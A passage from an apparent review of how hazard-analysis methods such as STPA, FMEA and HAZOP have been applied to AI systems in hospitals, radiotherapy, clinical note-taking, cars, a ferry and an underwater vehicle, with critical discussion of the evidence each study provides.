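| A warning of late-onset sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in premature babies (Netherlands) | Death or injury; lost time; damage to the physician's reputation; loss of privacy |
| A controller that sets insulin doses for people with diabetes (Canada) | Death or injury; lower quality of life; lost efficiency; lost money |
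| An image generator for storyboards | Loss of creativity, diversity, accessibility, efficiency, quality and reputation |

Some differences between the lists clearly come from the setting, since a poor storyboard would not kill anyone and caring for a premature baby involves no creative process to protect. Others may be oversights. The list for the sepsis warning includes privacy but the one for the insulin controller does not, although the controller also depends on a patient's medical data. A company that relied on the insulin controller's list might never examine who can see those data.

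Each system used a different kind of model, so the comparison also can't separate the effects of the setting from those of the technology. The sepsis warning used linear regression, a simple statistical method, the insulin controller learned by trial and error, and the image generator was a large generative model. The researchers probably reused material from the 2023 study for the image generator rather than doing a new test, because both analyses have the same six losses and the same numbers of artists and interviewees.

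### One score, several users

The drug risk score is a closer example of one AI system used in different settings. A doctor and a pharmacist may see the same score for the same patient, but they are under different pressures. Authorities can track how much a doctor prescribes, and the average score of the doctor's patients may also count, so a doctor may drop a high-scoring patient to protect that record. The patient then loses a source of care. A pharmacist can refuse to fill a prescription that looks too risky, which deprives the patient of one batch of medicine. A safeguard against one of these harms would not necessarily help with the other.

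Jatho and colleagues also asked whether the score might be used in background checks, lending or hiring. They recommend that analysts warn of such uses and that each use have its own STPA. This agrees with Khlaaf's argument for assessing each use separately, but the team did not carry out a second analysis, so it is unclear how much the findings would differ for another use.

The same model can have a different place in the control structure even when it does the same job. If a hospital lets physicians ignore the sepsis warning, Rismani and colleagues treat the warning as feedback to the physician, who decides what to do. If the hospital requires physicians to act on it, the warning system controls the physician. A false alarm then leads directly to tests or treatment rather than just distracting the physician. Two hospitals with identical software could therefore need different safeguards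 if their rules differ on this point.

### Adapting the methods to AI

PHASE leaves the steps of STPA mostly unchanged. Most of its additions help newcomers apply general terms such as "controller" to AI. The guide suggests drawing boundaries around data collection and processing, model building and integration, and use. Rismani and colleagues drew a control diagram for each of these three boundaries in each of the three systems, nine in total. They did not draw one for the inside of a model, partly because developers choose the training data and the architecture but don't directly control what the model learns.

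From the nine diagrams, the researchers identified three broad kinds of unsafe control action. Some were malfunctions, such as a pump releasing too little insulin. Others were poor decisions by designers or users. For instance, the team preparing the sepsis data might include clinical variables that already reveal a doctor's suspicion of sepsis. The model would then look accurate in testing but give no early warning, because it would be repeating that suspicion. The third kind came from poor communication, such as developers receiving the wrong safety requirements. A test of the model's accuracy might detect the first kind but could easily miss the other two.

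A second paper by Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues, *Concrete Safety for ML Problems* (2023), added an analysis of police facial recognition, with 21 hazards and 32 unsafe control actions. The analysis concentrated on the developers' decisions and traced each one to its effect on the police. For example, if developers measure success only by how often the software matches faces correctly, investigators may trust a match too much, and a judge may issue a warrant for someone who merely resembles the suspect. A witness shown that person's photograph may make the same mistake and seem to confirm the match.

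The researchers also sorted losses into those that individuals suffer and those that only a whole society can suffer, which kept the lists short enough to work with. This sorting partly answers the objection that STPA suits only harms with a single victim and a single controller, though the researchers still had to find someone whose decisions they could examine.

FMEA normally scores each failure once for everybody, so it needed a different change. In *FMEA-AI*, Li and Chignell (2022) have the team name the groups of users a failure may affect and include fairness in the likelihood and severity scores. They define fairness as the "proportional satisfaction of claims", roughly meaning that people should receive a good in proportion to the strength of their claim to it. For instance, two patients with the same illness have an equal claim to a correct discharge note.

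In the constructed hospital, suppose the summariser makes a serious error in 2% of notes for most patients but in 6% of notes for the one patient in ten who needed an interpreter. An ordinary FMEA would use the average rate, 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 6% = 2.4%, which would hide the gap. With a row for each group, the team would see that patients who needed an interpreter face three times the risk that other patients do. The team would still have to think of including that group. A note in *FMEA-AI* adds that companies may be able to measure how an AI system treats different groups, which would give them a better estimate of likelihood than a guess.

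FMEA also appears in general guidance. *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)*, an entry in the catalogue of responsible AI practices from Australia's science agency, CSIRO, describes it as a bottom-up assessment for project managers. The entry makes the method easier to find, but it is not evidence that the method works for AI.

### From hazard analysis back to a checklist

In *E-LENS*, Zhou and Chen (2025) adapted STPA to produce an assurance case, a structured argument with evidence that a system meets its requirements. Their analysis starts from ethical principles such as transparency and replaces unsafe control actions with "unethical AI actions". One example is the system giving a wrong explanation of its output. Zhou and Chen list four possible causes, including an unsuitable explanation method and unsuitable data, and derive requirements from them. The requirements become a checklist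 of questions. The AI supplier answers each question, and a validator accepts the answer or sends it back.

The result is more specific than a list of principles such as "be transparent". A supplier has to show how faithfully each explanation reflects the model's reasons. Some answers are measurements and others are written descriptions, so a validator gets more information than a ticked checklist would provide.

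However, much of the analysis is circular. In the worked example, one loss is "loss of documentation" about the data, the matching hazard is that nobody has obtained the documentation, and the constraint is that someone should document the data. A loss in the usual STPA sense would be a qualified applicant missing an interview because of her sex. An analyst who started from that loss might conclude that documentation was necessary, but might also find that recruiters never see the applications the software rejects.

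Zhou and Chen tried their platform on software that shortlists job applicants. Their seven stakeholder groups include suppliers, regulators, validators and people who use the AI to make decisions. The applicants could belong only to the general public, which is missing from the diagram of who depends on whom. The case study describes the questions and the approval process but reports no problems found or corrected. Using STPA's terms therefore doesn't ensure that an analysis covers the setting in which the AI is used. Analysts also have to ask who could lose something, and a list of principles can distract them from this.

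### Weak points in the evidence

The same people usually chose the system, drew the diagram, found the hazards and judged whether the findings were useful. The research teams also overlap. Rismani is an author of the image-generator study, PHASE, the first drug-score paper and the taxonomy by Shelby and colleagues, so agreement among these four papers is weaker support than agreement among four independent teams would be.

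Researchers also often lacked direct access to the systems they analysed. Jatho and colleagues had no access to the drug-score software or to the police version of the facial recognition system, and relied on manuals, patents, legal requirements and testimony. Such documents describe how people should use a system, but they rarely record that a pharmacist has two minutes for each customer or that investigators skip a required check. The researchers judged the documents sufficient, but warned that STPA depends on the experts in the team far more than conventional safety analyses do. In the image-generator study, four authors had some experience of FMEA and STPA from training or practice, but none was a safety engineer with ten years in the field.

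Readers can check only part of the analyses. The image-generator paper includes fewer than half of its 47 unsafe control actions, and its table of data-processing actions repeats the ones for model integration. In the first drug-score paper, 12 of the 13 unsafe control actions appear only as hazard numbers in table cells. One cell links the choice of the model's objective to nearly every hazard without describing when that choice would be dangerous. Leveson and Thomas require that context, and without it a developer doesn't know what to avoid.

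The way Rismani and colleagues judged success is also a problem. They compared their findings with published research and press reports, and treated hazards already reported there as helping to validate the analysis and the rest as new. Almost any plausible finding would therefore count in the methods' favour. An unreported hazard may be a real discovery, but it may also be a mistake, or so obvious to people in the industry that nobody wrote it down.

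Hindsight also affects the drug-score study. The study's main finding is that states adopted the score to prevent addiction and overdoses, while the software is designed to reduce the diversion of drugs to people who should not have them. A patient whom doctors refuse may turn to more dangerous illegal drugs, so reducing diversion could make it harder to prevent addiction and overdoses. Jatho and colleagues write that STPA revealed this mismatch almost immediately, whereas earlier researchers had needed substantial work to find it. But they chose the system because its risks were already known. A fairer test would give the manuals to a team that had never heard of the controversy.

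The analysis also relied on other research to show how serious the problem was. Listing "excessive false positives" as a hazard gave the team a reason to find out how common they were, but STPA could not measure that. The figures come from Angela Kilby's tests of models built on similar data, in which only 11% of the patients with the highest 1% of scores were true positives.

PHASE is meant for people without training in system safety. Four graduate students tried an early draft, and their comments improved its wording. The trial had no control group, and nobody compared the hazards the students identified with an expert's. Members of the same research group, including Kroll, Moon and Rostamzadeh (2022), interviewed 30 practitioners and concluded that STPA and FMEA could give practitioners' risk assessments a suitable structure, which is a reason to run a proper test but not a substitute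 for it.

None of the trials covers two newer kinds of product, chatbots and agents that carry out tasks by themselves. Jatho and colleagues planned to study content moderation by a language model next. Rismani and colleagues expect control diagrams to help with agents by showing where people lack control. But an agent could make such a diagram much harder to draw, because it may choose its own tools and so gain control actions the analysts never listed.

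Some of the findings would be easy to check. A company could run 1,000 captions with recent slang and 1,000 similar captions in standard English through its language filter. If the filter discarded 8% of the first set and 2% of the second, the company would have confirmed the hazard and measured its size. To check whether requirements arrived late, it could compare the date the product team received them with the date the training set was finished. The published trials report no such checks, nor any product changes that companies made because of the findings.

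The lack of changes may matter most. In *Unsafe at any AUC* (AUC is a common measure of a model's accuracy), Kroll (2026) draws lessons for AI from earlier disasters. He argues that people knew about the hazards in advance, but social, political and economic pressures kept them from acting. If the same is true of AI companies, a longer list of hazards will achieve little unless it reaches someone with the authority and time to act on it. STPA can at least include that person in its diagram, but researchers outside the company cannot tell whether that person will read the analysis.

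## Analyses of AI in hospitals

Hospital staff are better placed than outside researchers to act on a hazard analysis, because they can change the process they studied. Hazard analysis also has a longer history in medicine than in most fields that now use AI. Makers of medical devices must manage risk throughout a product's life, and they usually follow the international standard ISO 14971. They list the hazards, estimate and reduce the risks, and watch for new ones after the product goes on sale. The standard lets makers choose their own method, and it uses "hazard" in the broader sense of any potential source of harm.

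Radiotherapy departments, which treat cancer with radiation, have had extra encouragement to use hazard analysis. In 2003 the American Association of Physicists in Medicine (AAPM) set up Task Group 100 to investigate it. In its final report in 2016, the group explained FMEA in detail and worked through an example with 216 failure modes. It hoped that departments would drop checks that achieved little and spend the time on the most dangerous failures.

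### Sixty-two radiotherapy studies

Hindmarsh, Dieterich and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy*, found 62 published analyses of treatment with X-ray beams. Of these, 48 used FMEA much as Task Group 100 described it, six used variants of FMEA, and six used STPA. Eleven used fault trees, nine of them alongside an FMEA.

Medical physicists, who look after the machines and the doses, took part in 92% of the studies, and doctors in 75%. Radiation therapists, who operate the machines, or dosimetrists, who plan the doses, took part in 71%. A third of the teams had a facilitator, usually someone who knew the method. In eight studies physicists did all the work, which is a weakness if therapists know more about what happens in the treatment room.

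The studies reported 579 high-risk failure modes in patients' treatment, about 317 of them distinct. Half arose while staff were delivering the treatment, and a quarter arose in planning the dose or in contouring (outlining the tumour and nearby organs on a scan).

However, teams set the threshold for "high-risk" anywhere from an RPN of 20 to an RPN of 300. Results also varied among three cancer centres in Brazil that used the same threshold and analysed the same kind of treatment. One centre rated 22 of its 135 failure modes as high-risk, and another rated 110 of 146. The review lists 115 high-risk failures for the third centre but only 104 failures in total, so the two figures cannot be counts of the same thing. The first centre may have been safer, or its team may have scored similar risks lower, since FMEA teams often disagree about scores.

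Most of the remedies added work for staff. New or changed procedures appeared in 62% of the studies, extra checks in 54% and training in 44%. No study discussed removing a check that guarded against a minor failure, although Task Group 100 had wanted departments to remove such checks. Hindmarsh and colleagues suggest that adding a check is quicker than redesigning a process, and that a department often can't change the vendor's software. FMEA's scoring may also encourage extra checks, because a new check lowers the RPN even if the cause of the failure remains.

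### Two machines that adapt to the patient

Few of the 62 studies involved AI. Five examined Ethos, a treatment system made by Varian, and two examined the Radiation Planning Assistant, a tool that automates contouring and planning. In one of the Assistant studies, the team listed 290 failure modes but considered only 126 specific to the tool.

In ordinary radiotherapy, staff make a plan from one scan and use it for several weeks. Ethos lets them take a new scan at each session and adapt the plan while the patient lies on the table. Neural networks outline organs on the new scan, and more conventional software calculates the doses. Staff correct the outlines and decide whether to use the new plan, but an error in an outline can still affect the dose.

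*Systems-theoretic process analysis of a CT-guided online adaptive radiation therapy system* (Foote, McClatchy and colleagues, 2025) applies STPA to Ethos at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston. *A prospective hazard analysis of real-time adaptive helical tomotherapy* (Hindmarsh, Crowe and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA to Accuray's Radixact Synchrony, which takes X-ray images every few seconds during treatment, estimates how the tumour is moving and shifts the beam to follow it. The paper describes no machine learning in Synchrony, so it is safer to count the study as evidence about automation than about AI.

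| | Ethos in Boston | Radixact Synchrony |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tasks | Outlining organs, calculating a new plan | Tracking the tumour, moving the beam |
| Losses | 5 | 4 |
| Control actions | 119 | 21 |
| Unsafe control actions | 496 | 108 |
| Causes | 2,026 instances of 12 recurring causes | 595 causal scenarios |
| Chosen for further work | 239 unsafe control actions | 61 causal scenarios |

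The losses were similar. Both teams included injury to patients and staff, damage to equipment and damage to the hospital's reputation.

### Who controls the outlines in Boston

Four physicists, a physics resident and two dosimetrists did the Boston analysis. They met for an hour each month for a year and worked for several hours between meetings. Doctors and therapists commented on the workflow and safety but were not part of the core team.

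The most common causes of unsafe control actions were distraction or forgetting (20%), rushing (17%) and poor training (16%). Delay was by far the most common hazard. It can be dangerous in adaptive treatment because the patient's organs may move while staff are still working, so the new plan may no longer fit.

Foote and colleagues conclude that most of the unsafe control actions came from people's interactions with the system and not from system failures. That conclusion follows partly from their diagram, in which staff are the controllers and Ethos gives no commands. "Ethos provides a wrong outline of the bladder" therefore could not appear as an unsafe control action, and the error would appear instead through someone's failure to correct it. An analyst who drew Ethos as a controller, as Rismani and colleagues did with a sepsis warning that doctors had to obey, might have attributed more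 of the danger to the software.

The team dropped 257 of the 496 unsafe control actions because existing checks would probably detect them. This made the list manageable but departs from the STPA handbook, in which analysts assume that safeguards fail. Many of the contouring errors stayed on the list with a "medium" rating for detection, since a doctor reviews the outlines before the software makes a plan. The team was right to keep them, because the doctor does that review while the patient is waiting on the table and could miss a bad outline by rushing, just as a colleague could.

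The hospital then introduced formal qualification for staff who use Ethos, a team meeting before each session, a physicist's review of each plan before the doctor sees it, and a second physicist's review after each session. Like the remedies in the radiotherapy review, these take staff time. The team chose automation least often as a remedy, partly because many of the problems arose when nobody reviewed the automated system's output. Foote and colleagues expect some of the extra steps may become unnecessary once adaptive treatment is routine.

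The team could not measure whether the changes reduced errors, because they changed the workflow and the analysis at the same time. They report that in more than 600 treatment sessions, staff saw no unsafe control action that was missing from the list. But the team was still working on the list during the first year of treatment, so the list could include problems that staff had already met. Even if the list had been fixed in advance, this result would show only that unlisted unsafe control actions probably occur in fewer than one session in 200.

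### Settings that nobody wrote down

In the Synchrony analysis, by contrast, four physicists from outside the department, all with experience of hazard analysis, led the work. Two physicists and two radiation therapists from the hospital supplied the local knowledge and checked the results. The researchers estimate that an experienced team would need 200 to 250 hours of work for a similar analysis.

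They treated Accuray's tracking software as a black box, because the hospital controls only its settings. One of the 108 unsafe control actions was that a therapist does not enter the patient's own tracking settings when loading the plan. The scenarios explain how this could happen:

- The therapist believes the default settings are suitable.
- Nobody has recorded the patient's settings.
- Someone has recorded them in the wrong place.
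- The software returns to its defaults before treatment.

With the wrong settings, the machine may keep pausing the beam, or it may tolerate too much movement and track the tumour badly. Accuray's manual already lists the settings as a remaining risk. The local analysis added the reasons staff in this department might get them wrong. In response, the hospital decided to test how sensitive the tracking is to each setting, write a short guide for therapists, and work out the best way to record changes.

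The department could not follow up all 595 scenarios, so its staff rated how interesting each one was. A scenario was interesting if existing checks did not cover it, if it was new or specific to Synchrony, or if it would be hard to prevent. The researchers used these ratings to set aside 440 scenarios, many of which existing practice already dealt with. This is a sensible way to find gaps, but it could exclude a familiar danger whose existing check works badly. Hindmarsh and colleagues acknowledge that recent experience influenced the ratings and that other departments should not adopt the resulting priorities.

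They also attribute some of the scenarios to their own choice of hazards, which included mental distress to patients or staff, so even small annoyances counted. They advise later teams to restrict the losses to truly unacceptable outcomes. For a hospital with little time, this may save more work than any ranking method.

The Boston team examined what staff do with the outlines, and the Synchrony team examined the settings, so neither study reveals much about how the automated software itself fails. A department that wants to know how often a neural network misplaces the edge of a bladder would have to measure it, ideally on its own patients.

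### The same machine in different departments

Several departments have analysed Ethos, so comparing their findings can show how much the setting matters. The number of findings is a poor basis for comparison, because the analysts divided the work more or less finely and set different boundaries for their analyses. Foote and colleagues identified 496 unsafe control actions, while the radiotherapy review lists an earlier STPA of Ethos with 119 and a study of decisions during the treatment session with 18.

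Most earlier analyses came from departments that used Ethos with ARIA, Varian's own software for managing patients' records and appointments. The Boston hospital used a competitor's product, MOSAIQ, along with its own ordering system and a third company's contouring software. Many of the unsafe control actions it identified involved information that staff had to move between these products by hand. For instance, a therapist might forget to copy a patient's positioning instructions from MOSAIQ into Ethos, or might not know where to enter them. Existing checks were unlikely to catch this.

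Varian could hardly have found such a problem by analysing Ethos alone, and could not have examined the hospital's ordering system without the hospital's help. A department that used ARIA might also have missed the problem in its own analysis, because its staff may not have to do the same copying.

The analyses differed less in the remedies they recommended than in the causes they identified. A team in Germany used FMEA on Ethos and found that many of the 20 highest-ranked failures involved staff not reviewing every part of the plan. Foote and colleagues found the same weakness, and note that other analyses also recommended checklists, training and better coordination. This overlap is some evidence for a general assessment. A hospital new to Ethos could adopt those measures without doing any analysis, but it still wouldn't know which instructions its own therapists have to copy by hand.

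After a year, the German team compared its FMEA with all the safety events that staff had reported. Some of the original concerns turned out not to apply, and several failures had occurred that the team had not foreseen. The Boston team reported no such surprises, but this doesn't show that STPA did better, because its list was still growing and was so long that almost any mistake might match an entry. The German follow-up is more useful to other hospitals because it shows where a finished analysis was wrong.

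The two teams also used different methods. Foote and colleagues cite a study, co-written by Leveson, that applied FMEA and STPA to the same kind of radiosurgery and concluded that analysts should not expect the same results from both. The copying problem is clearly local, but many of the other differences between the Boston and German lists may not be.

### Computer-aided diagnosis

In computer-aided diagnosis, a machine learning model examines a medical image and proposes a diagnosis. Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp (2026), in *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*, used STPA to study how doctors work with such models. They argue that ISO 14971 does not adequately address doctors misunderstanding a model or trusting it too much.

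The analysis lists four losses, five hazards, five control actions, 12 unsafe control actions and 22 loss scenarios. It covers the diagnosis, its explanation and the doctor's review. The researchers left out errors in the data and the algorithm to concentrate on the interaction between the doctor and the system. In one unsafe control action, the system gives an unclear or incomplete explanation. In another, the doctor does not check the diagnosis properly.

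From these findings Hagiwara and colleagues derived six design guidelines:

- Explain results clearly.
- Show how reliable the system is.
- Let doctors ask for more explanation.
- Discourage both blind trust and blanket rejection.
- Point out conflicts between explanations.
- Avoid overloading the doctor.

The guidelines are reasonable, but a harm taxonomy with an entry for overreliance might have led to several of them. One reason is that the study's first hazard is the doctor relying too heavily on the system, which in Leveson and Thomas's terms is a possible cause of a hazard, not a hazard itself. If the hazard had been "a patient with skin cancer goes without treatment", the analysts might also have asked whether the clinic calls patients back after an uncertain result. The study also doesn't describe a particular clinic, so a designer can't learn from it how long a doctor has for each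 image or who gives a second opinion.

Hagiwara and colleagues tested one idea from the guidelines on 40 images of moles and melanomas. Techniques for showing which parts of an image influenced a model sometimes highlight different parts, and the researchers propose warning the doctor when the techniques disagree. They measured agreement between two techniques by dividing the area both highlighted by the total area either highlighted, so 0 means no overlap and 1 means a perfect match. They treated 0.4 or less as low agreement.

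The average was only 0.13, with a variance of 0.01. On those figures, the share of images that scored above 0.4 can be no more than

0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.27²) ≈ 12%

where 0.27 is the distance from the average to the threshold. A warning based on this measure would therefore appear for nearly every patient, and doctors would soon learn to ignore it. The researchers illustrate the warning with a mole that scored 0.363, which they describe as relatively low, though it is almost three times the average. A second measure, which compares the medical concepts behind each diagnosis, showed more agreement (0.70 on average) and might be a better basis for a warning.

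The test doesn't validate the guidelines, because no doctors took part and the researchers did not report whether the model was wrong more often when the techniques disagreed. They acknowledge that the techniques can agree when a diagnosis is wrong and disagree when it is correct, and they plan studies with clinicians.

Hagiwara and colleagues' prototype screen also includes summaries and suggested next steps written by a language model. They warn that doctors may rely on the summaries without reading the explanations underneath, but none of the five control actions in their STPA belongs to the language model. Adding a safeguard changed the system, so the analysis needed another round.

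### AI note-takers under England's safety standards

In England, the law divides hazard analysis between the maker of a digital product and the organisation that uses it, under two standards described in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* (Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues, 2025). DCB0129 requires the maker to assess the risks of the product's design, and DCB0160 requires each organisation that deploys it to assess the risks in its own setting, from installation through updates to withdrawal. A clinician trained in digital safety must carry out each assessment.

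The maker of a product can reuse one safety case for every hospital that buys it, but each hospital also needs its own. *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response*, a plan for a study of AI in emergency care, describes a clinical safety case as an argument, with evidence, that a technology is acceptably safe in a particular clinical setting. The supporting hazard log records each hazard's discovery, risk score, mitigation and later monitoring, as NHS England's *Clinical Safety* sets out for suppliers.

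AI note-takers, or "ambient scribes", are a good test of this arrangement. They listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note, so they resemble the summariser in the constructed example. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, a review of the technology, cites one study in which 70% of draft notes contained at least one error. In another, the tools omitted or got wrong an average of 26.3% of the key clinical details.

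TORTUS, which makes one of these tools, based its assessment of errors on DCB0129. It sorted the model's false statements into complete inventions (43%), contradictions of the clinical facts (30%), mixtures of unrelated topics (17%) and unsupported claims about causes (10%). HAZOP's guide words "as well as" and "reverse" would prompt a team to look for the first two kinds. TORTUS then judged how much harm an error could do if no clinician reviewed the note. STPA also assumes the worst case. This assumption suits a company that can't know how carefully its customers' doctors will read the notes.

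NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* tells hospitals and other care providers to write their own safety case and hazard log. It lists missing information, wrong context and delayed notes among the possible hazards. A tool might, for example, record a patient's hypothetical remark as a confirmed diagnosis. It might also work less well for people with certain accents or speech impairments, and doctors may trust it too much.

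NHS England also explains why a scribe's connection to the patient record matters. Suppose two clinics use the same scribe. In the first, the software files each note in the record open on the doctor's screen. In the second, the doctor pastes the text into a separate program and could put it in the wrong patient's record. The maker's safety case would be identical for both clinics, but only the second needs a safeguard against pasting errors. The first needs to know what happens if the doctor opens another patient's record before the scribe has finished.

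The local analysis has become more important since July 2026. According to NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), the UK's device regulator has confirmed that scribes are not medical devices if they only transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review. NHS England says the makers of these scribes must still comply with DCB0129, as medical device makers must even after completing an ISO 14971 assessment. But the exemption from device regulation depends on review by a clinician, and only the organisation using the scribe can find out whether its clinicians have time to review its output properly.

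Patients sometimes catch errors that clinicians miss. TNW's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* supports a watchdog's proposal that clinics tell patients when they use an AI scribe and give them the notes to check. A local analysis could include this check but should not depend on it, because a patient may not recognise a drug's name, and some patients can't read the notes.

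Many organisations do no documented analysis. Oskrochi and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations in England, and 178 of them reported a total of 14,747 deployments of digital products. Where organisations gave information about assurance, 17.3% of deployments had safety cases under both standards and 70.1% had neither. These figures cover all kinds of digital products, so they don't show how often hospitals analyse AI. Some hospitals may also have considered the risks without writing a safety case, and some of the safety cases may be poor.

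Nobody collects the safety cases centrally, and Oskrochi and colleagues want a public database of them. Hospitals could use it to see which hazards others had found with the same scribe, and researchers could check how much the local analyses differ. NHS England plans to publish example hazard logs and safety cases for scribes during 2026 and 2027, which could help organisations new to the work. But if hospitals copy the examples without studying their own clinics, the hazard log will become another general list, and a clinic that pastes its notes by hand may have the same entries as one that does not.

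## Analyses of AI in vehicles, ships and industrial plant

A summariser can harm a patient only through someone who acts on its text. In an automated car or ferry, software moves the machine itself, and people may have only seconds to intervene. The car industry's main safety standard, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems, such as a failed chip or a programming error. But a car can also hit a stopped van without any malfunction, for example if low sunlight at a tunnel exit dazzles its camera for a second and the software does not detect the van.

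### Danger without a fault

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that come from "functional insufficiencies". The insufficiency may be in a part's performance, as when a camera is dazzled, or in the specification, as when designers told the car to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead but never considered a ladder sticking out behind it. The standard includes reasonably foreseeable misuse but excludes cyberattacks and deliberate abuse.

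The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. According to *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025), the goal is to reduce the risk from both known and unknown hazardous scenarios. Once engineers know that tunnel exits are a problem, they can add a second sensor or make the car slow down. They can't write a test for a scenario nobody has thought of, so they have to search for unknown hazards by driving and simulating under varied conditions, then estimate the remaining risk.

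ISO notes that these problems particularly affect machine learning. A model may fail to recognise part of its surroundings, respond differently to slightly different sensor readings, or make an unexpected decision. STPA suits this standard well but lacks the risk rating that ISO 26262 requires. *Complying with ISO 26262 and ISO/SAE 21434* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) adds one.

### Safety requirements for machine learning

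ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adapts both standards to AI in vehicles, mainly machine learning. It also covers AI that does not have to interpret the road, such as software that tunes an engine. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 26262 to a model that estimates a battery's remaining charge.

The main addition is that developers must analyse the training data for safety as well as the finished model. For the tunnel exit, they might check whether the training images include low sun, and whether the people who labelled them could make out a stationary van. The document also covers monitoring on the road, retraining and renewed approval, and includes an example of STPA in an annex. ISO considers the uses of AI too varied for detailed rules, so the developers on each project have to make their own argument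 that their AI is safe enough.

The document does not cover hazard analysis of the whole vehicle, which engineers do under other standards before passing the resulting safety requirements to the AI developers. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises this arrangement for assuming that someone has already translated an acceptable risk for the vehicle into a target for the AI component. No such translation is available for Level 3 cars, which drive themselves in certain conditions but can ask the driver to take over.

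A constructed example shows the difficulty. Suppose a model misses a pedestrian in 1% of images, and the car takes ten images of her before it is too late to brake. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing her in all ten would be

0.01¹⁰ = 10⁻²⁰

which is negligible. But a dark coat that hides her in one image will probably hide her in the next, so the real chance could be close to 1%. The error rate per image therefore does not tell engineers how often the car will hit someone.

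Both documents are likely to change. ISO marked ISO 21448 for revision in October 2025 and ISO/PAS 8800 in February 2026.

### An STPA of a motorway autopilot

*UniSTPA* (Kou, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) analyses a Level 3 function that drives a car on motorways. The function uses an "end-to-end" model, trained as a whole to turn sensor readings into steering and braking. The model still has separate modules for perception, for navigation, and for prediction and planning.

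The researchers listed four losses: injury, damage to the car, traffic violations or disruption, and loss of users' trust. Their six hazards were that the car

- does not keep its correct position in the lane
- does not keep a safe distance from other road users
- follows an unreasonable path
- operates outside the conditions it was designed for
- responds wrongly to traffic signals
- fails to hand over control safely when the system degrades.

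Kou and colleagues argue that analysts usually treat the AI model as a single controller and study it only in operation. They therefore drew a control structure that showed the modules inside the model and covered five stages: design of the simulated scenes, data preparation, training, verification and deployment.

They published 14 representative unsafe control actions, 11 of which occur before the car reaches a customer. For example, developers may leave out scenes in which cars weave across one another at slip roads, or may train the model to favour fast cruising over safe merging. On the road, the system may not alert the driver when conditions exceed its limits. The researchers give four possible causes for that failure: the monitoring reacts poorly to sudden changes, the message arrives late, the threshold is wrong, or the driver does not notice the alert at high speed, which is the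 only one of the four that a louder alert would fix.

Kou and colleagues write that traditional STPA would have missed most of the unsafe control actions, but they did not run a traditional STPA for comparison. Rismani and colleagues had already used unmodified STPA to study data processing for an image generator. Some of the 14 entries describe poor performance rather than control actions. One is inaccurate prediction of when other drivers will change lanes, which does not identify who decided that the predictions were good enough.

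The hazard list also has weaknesses. It links an unreasonable path to traffic violations and lost trust, but not to injury. Misreading the route at a motorway interchange therefore appears to endanger nobody, even though the car might swerve across two lanes to reach its exit. The researchers also describe the hazards as those of an "urban" system. If they carried the list over from a city version, they may have missed hazards that matter more on motorways.

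### A ferry in fog

Gomola and Utne worked from the design documents of a real Norwegian ferry that carries up to 600 passengers and 200 cars. A system called MarCrew warns the navigator of possible collisions. It can also follow a route by itself, but the navigator has to approve any change of course.

The control structure had nine controllers, including the navigator, the electronic chart and the collision avoidance software, with 57 control actions between them. The seven hazards included an unavoidable course towards another vessel, a fixed object or the shore. Others were misjudging the surroundings, sending wrong information to other ships, data theft and hijacking.

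The researchers then closely examined two functions, one that predicts where nearby vessels will go and one that uses those predictions to calculate the risk of collision. For each, they worked through 37 questions, such as whether a value could be out of date by the time the software uses it. They identified 24 software failures that the design could allow, 19 in the prediction function and five that could follow in the risk calculation.

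MarCrew is intended to operate in waves below 1.5 metres, wind below 20 knots and visibility above half a nautical mile. At its average speed of 12 knots, the ferry covers half a nautical mile in two and a half minutes. If a boat that far away approaches head-on at the same speed, the two meet in 75 seconds.

In the scenario that Gomola and Utne describe in most detail, thick fog reduces visibility below the limit, but the ferry stays in automatic mode. The prediction function omits an approaching boat, so the risk calculation shows no danger and the navigator, who can't see the boat in the fog, gets no warning. The command that should return the ferry to manual control depends on the same calculation, so the software never issues it. The warning, the switch to manual control and the lookout can therefore all fail when the function omits a boat in fog, although an analyst who considered each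 separately might have counted them as three independent safeguards.

Several of the proposed remedies also return control to the navigator. Gomola and Utne warn that this may not be enough, because operators in studies of ships that hold their position automatically struggled when they suddenly had to take over. The researchers had no failure rates, so they could not say how likely the collision was. They also note that analysts can examine a neural network's inner workings only to a limited extent. The analysis is therefore better evidence for using STPA on conventional software than on machine learning.

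### HAZOP on an underwater vehicle

*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) adapts HAZOP to systems that use machine learning and applies it to an underwater vehicle that has to find and enter a dock. An object-detection model locates the dock in camera images, and other software plans a path to it.

The researchers divided the work into 11 nodes at three levels. The system level covers the user, the hardware and data transmission. The lifecycle level covers collecting, labelling and preparing data, choosing the training settings, deploying the model, and working out positions. The third level covers the inside of the model, where one group of layers extracts image features and another detects objects.

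They redefined three standard guide words and added five. The last column below applies each word to pictures of the dock, with constructed examples.

| Guide word | Meaning for machine learning | Pictures of the dock |
|---|---|---|
| Part of (redefined) | An incomplete structure, definition or setting | The labelling rules do not cover a half-hidden dock |
| Less (redefined) | Less data | Few pictures come from murky water |
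| More (redefined) | A large amount of data | Thousands of pictures show the same dock |
| Wrong (new) | A wrong setting or value | Someone labels a rock as the dock |
| Invalid (new) | Data that may conflict with another component | The picture format does not suit the model |
| Incomplete (new) | An incomplete value | Part of the picture is missing |
| Perturbed (new) | An attacker has altered the data | Someone has planted misleading pictures |
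| Incapable (new) | Nobody can label part of the data | The water is too cloudy to tell what is there |

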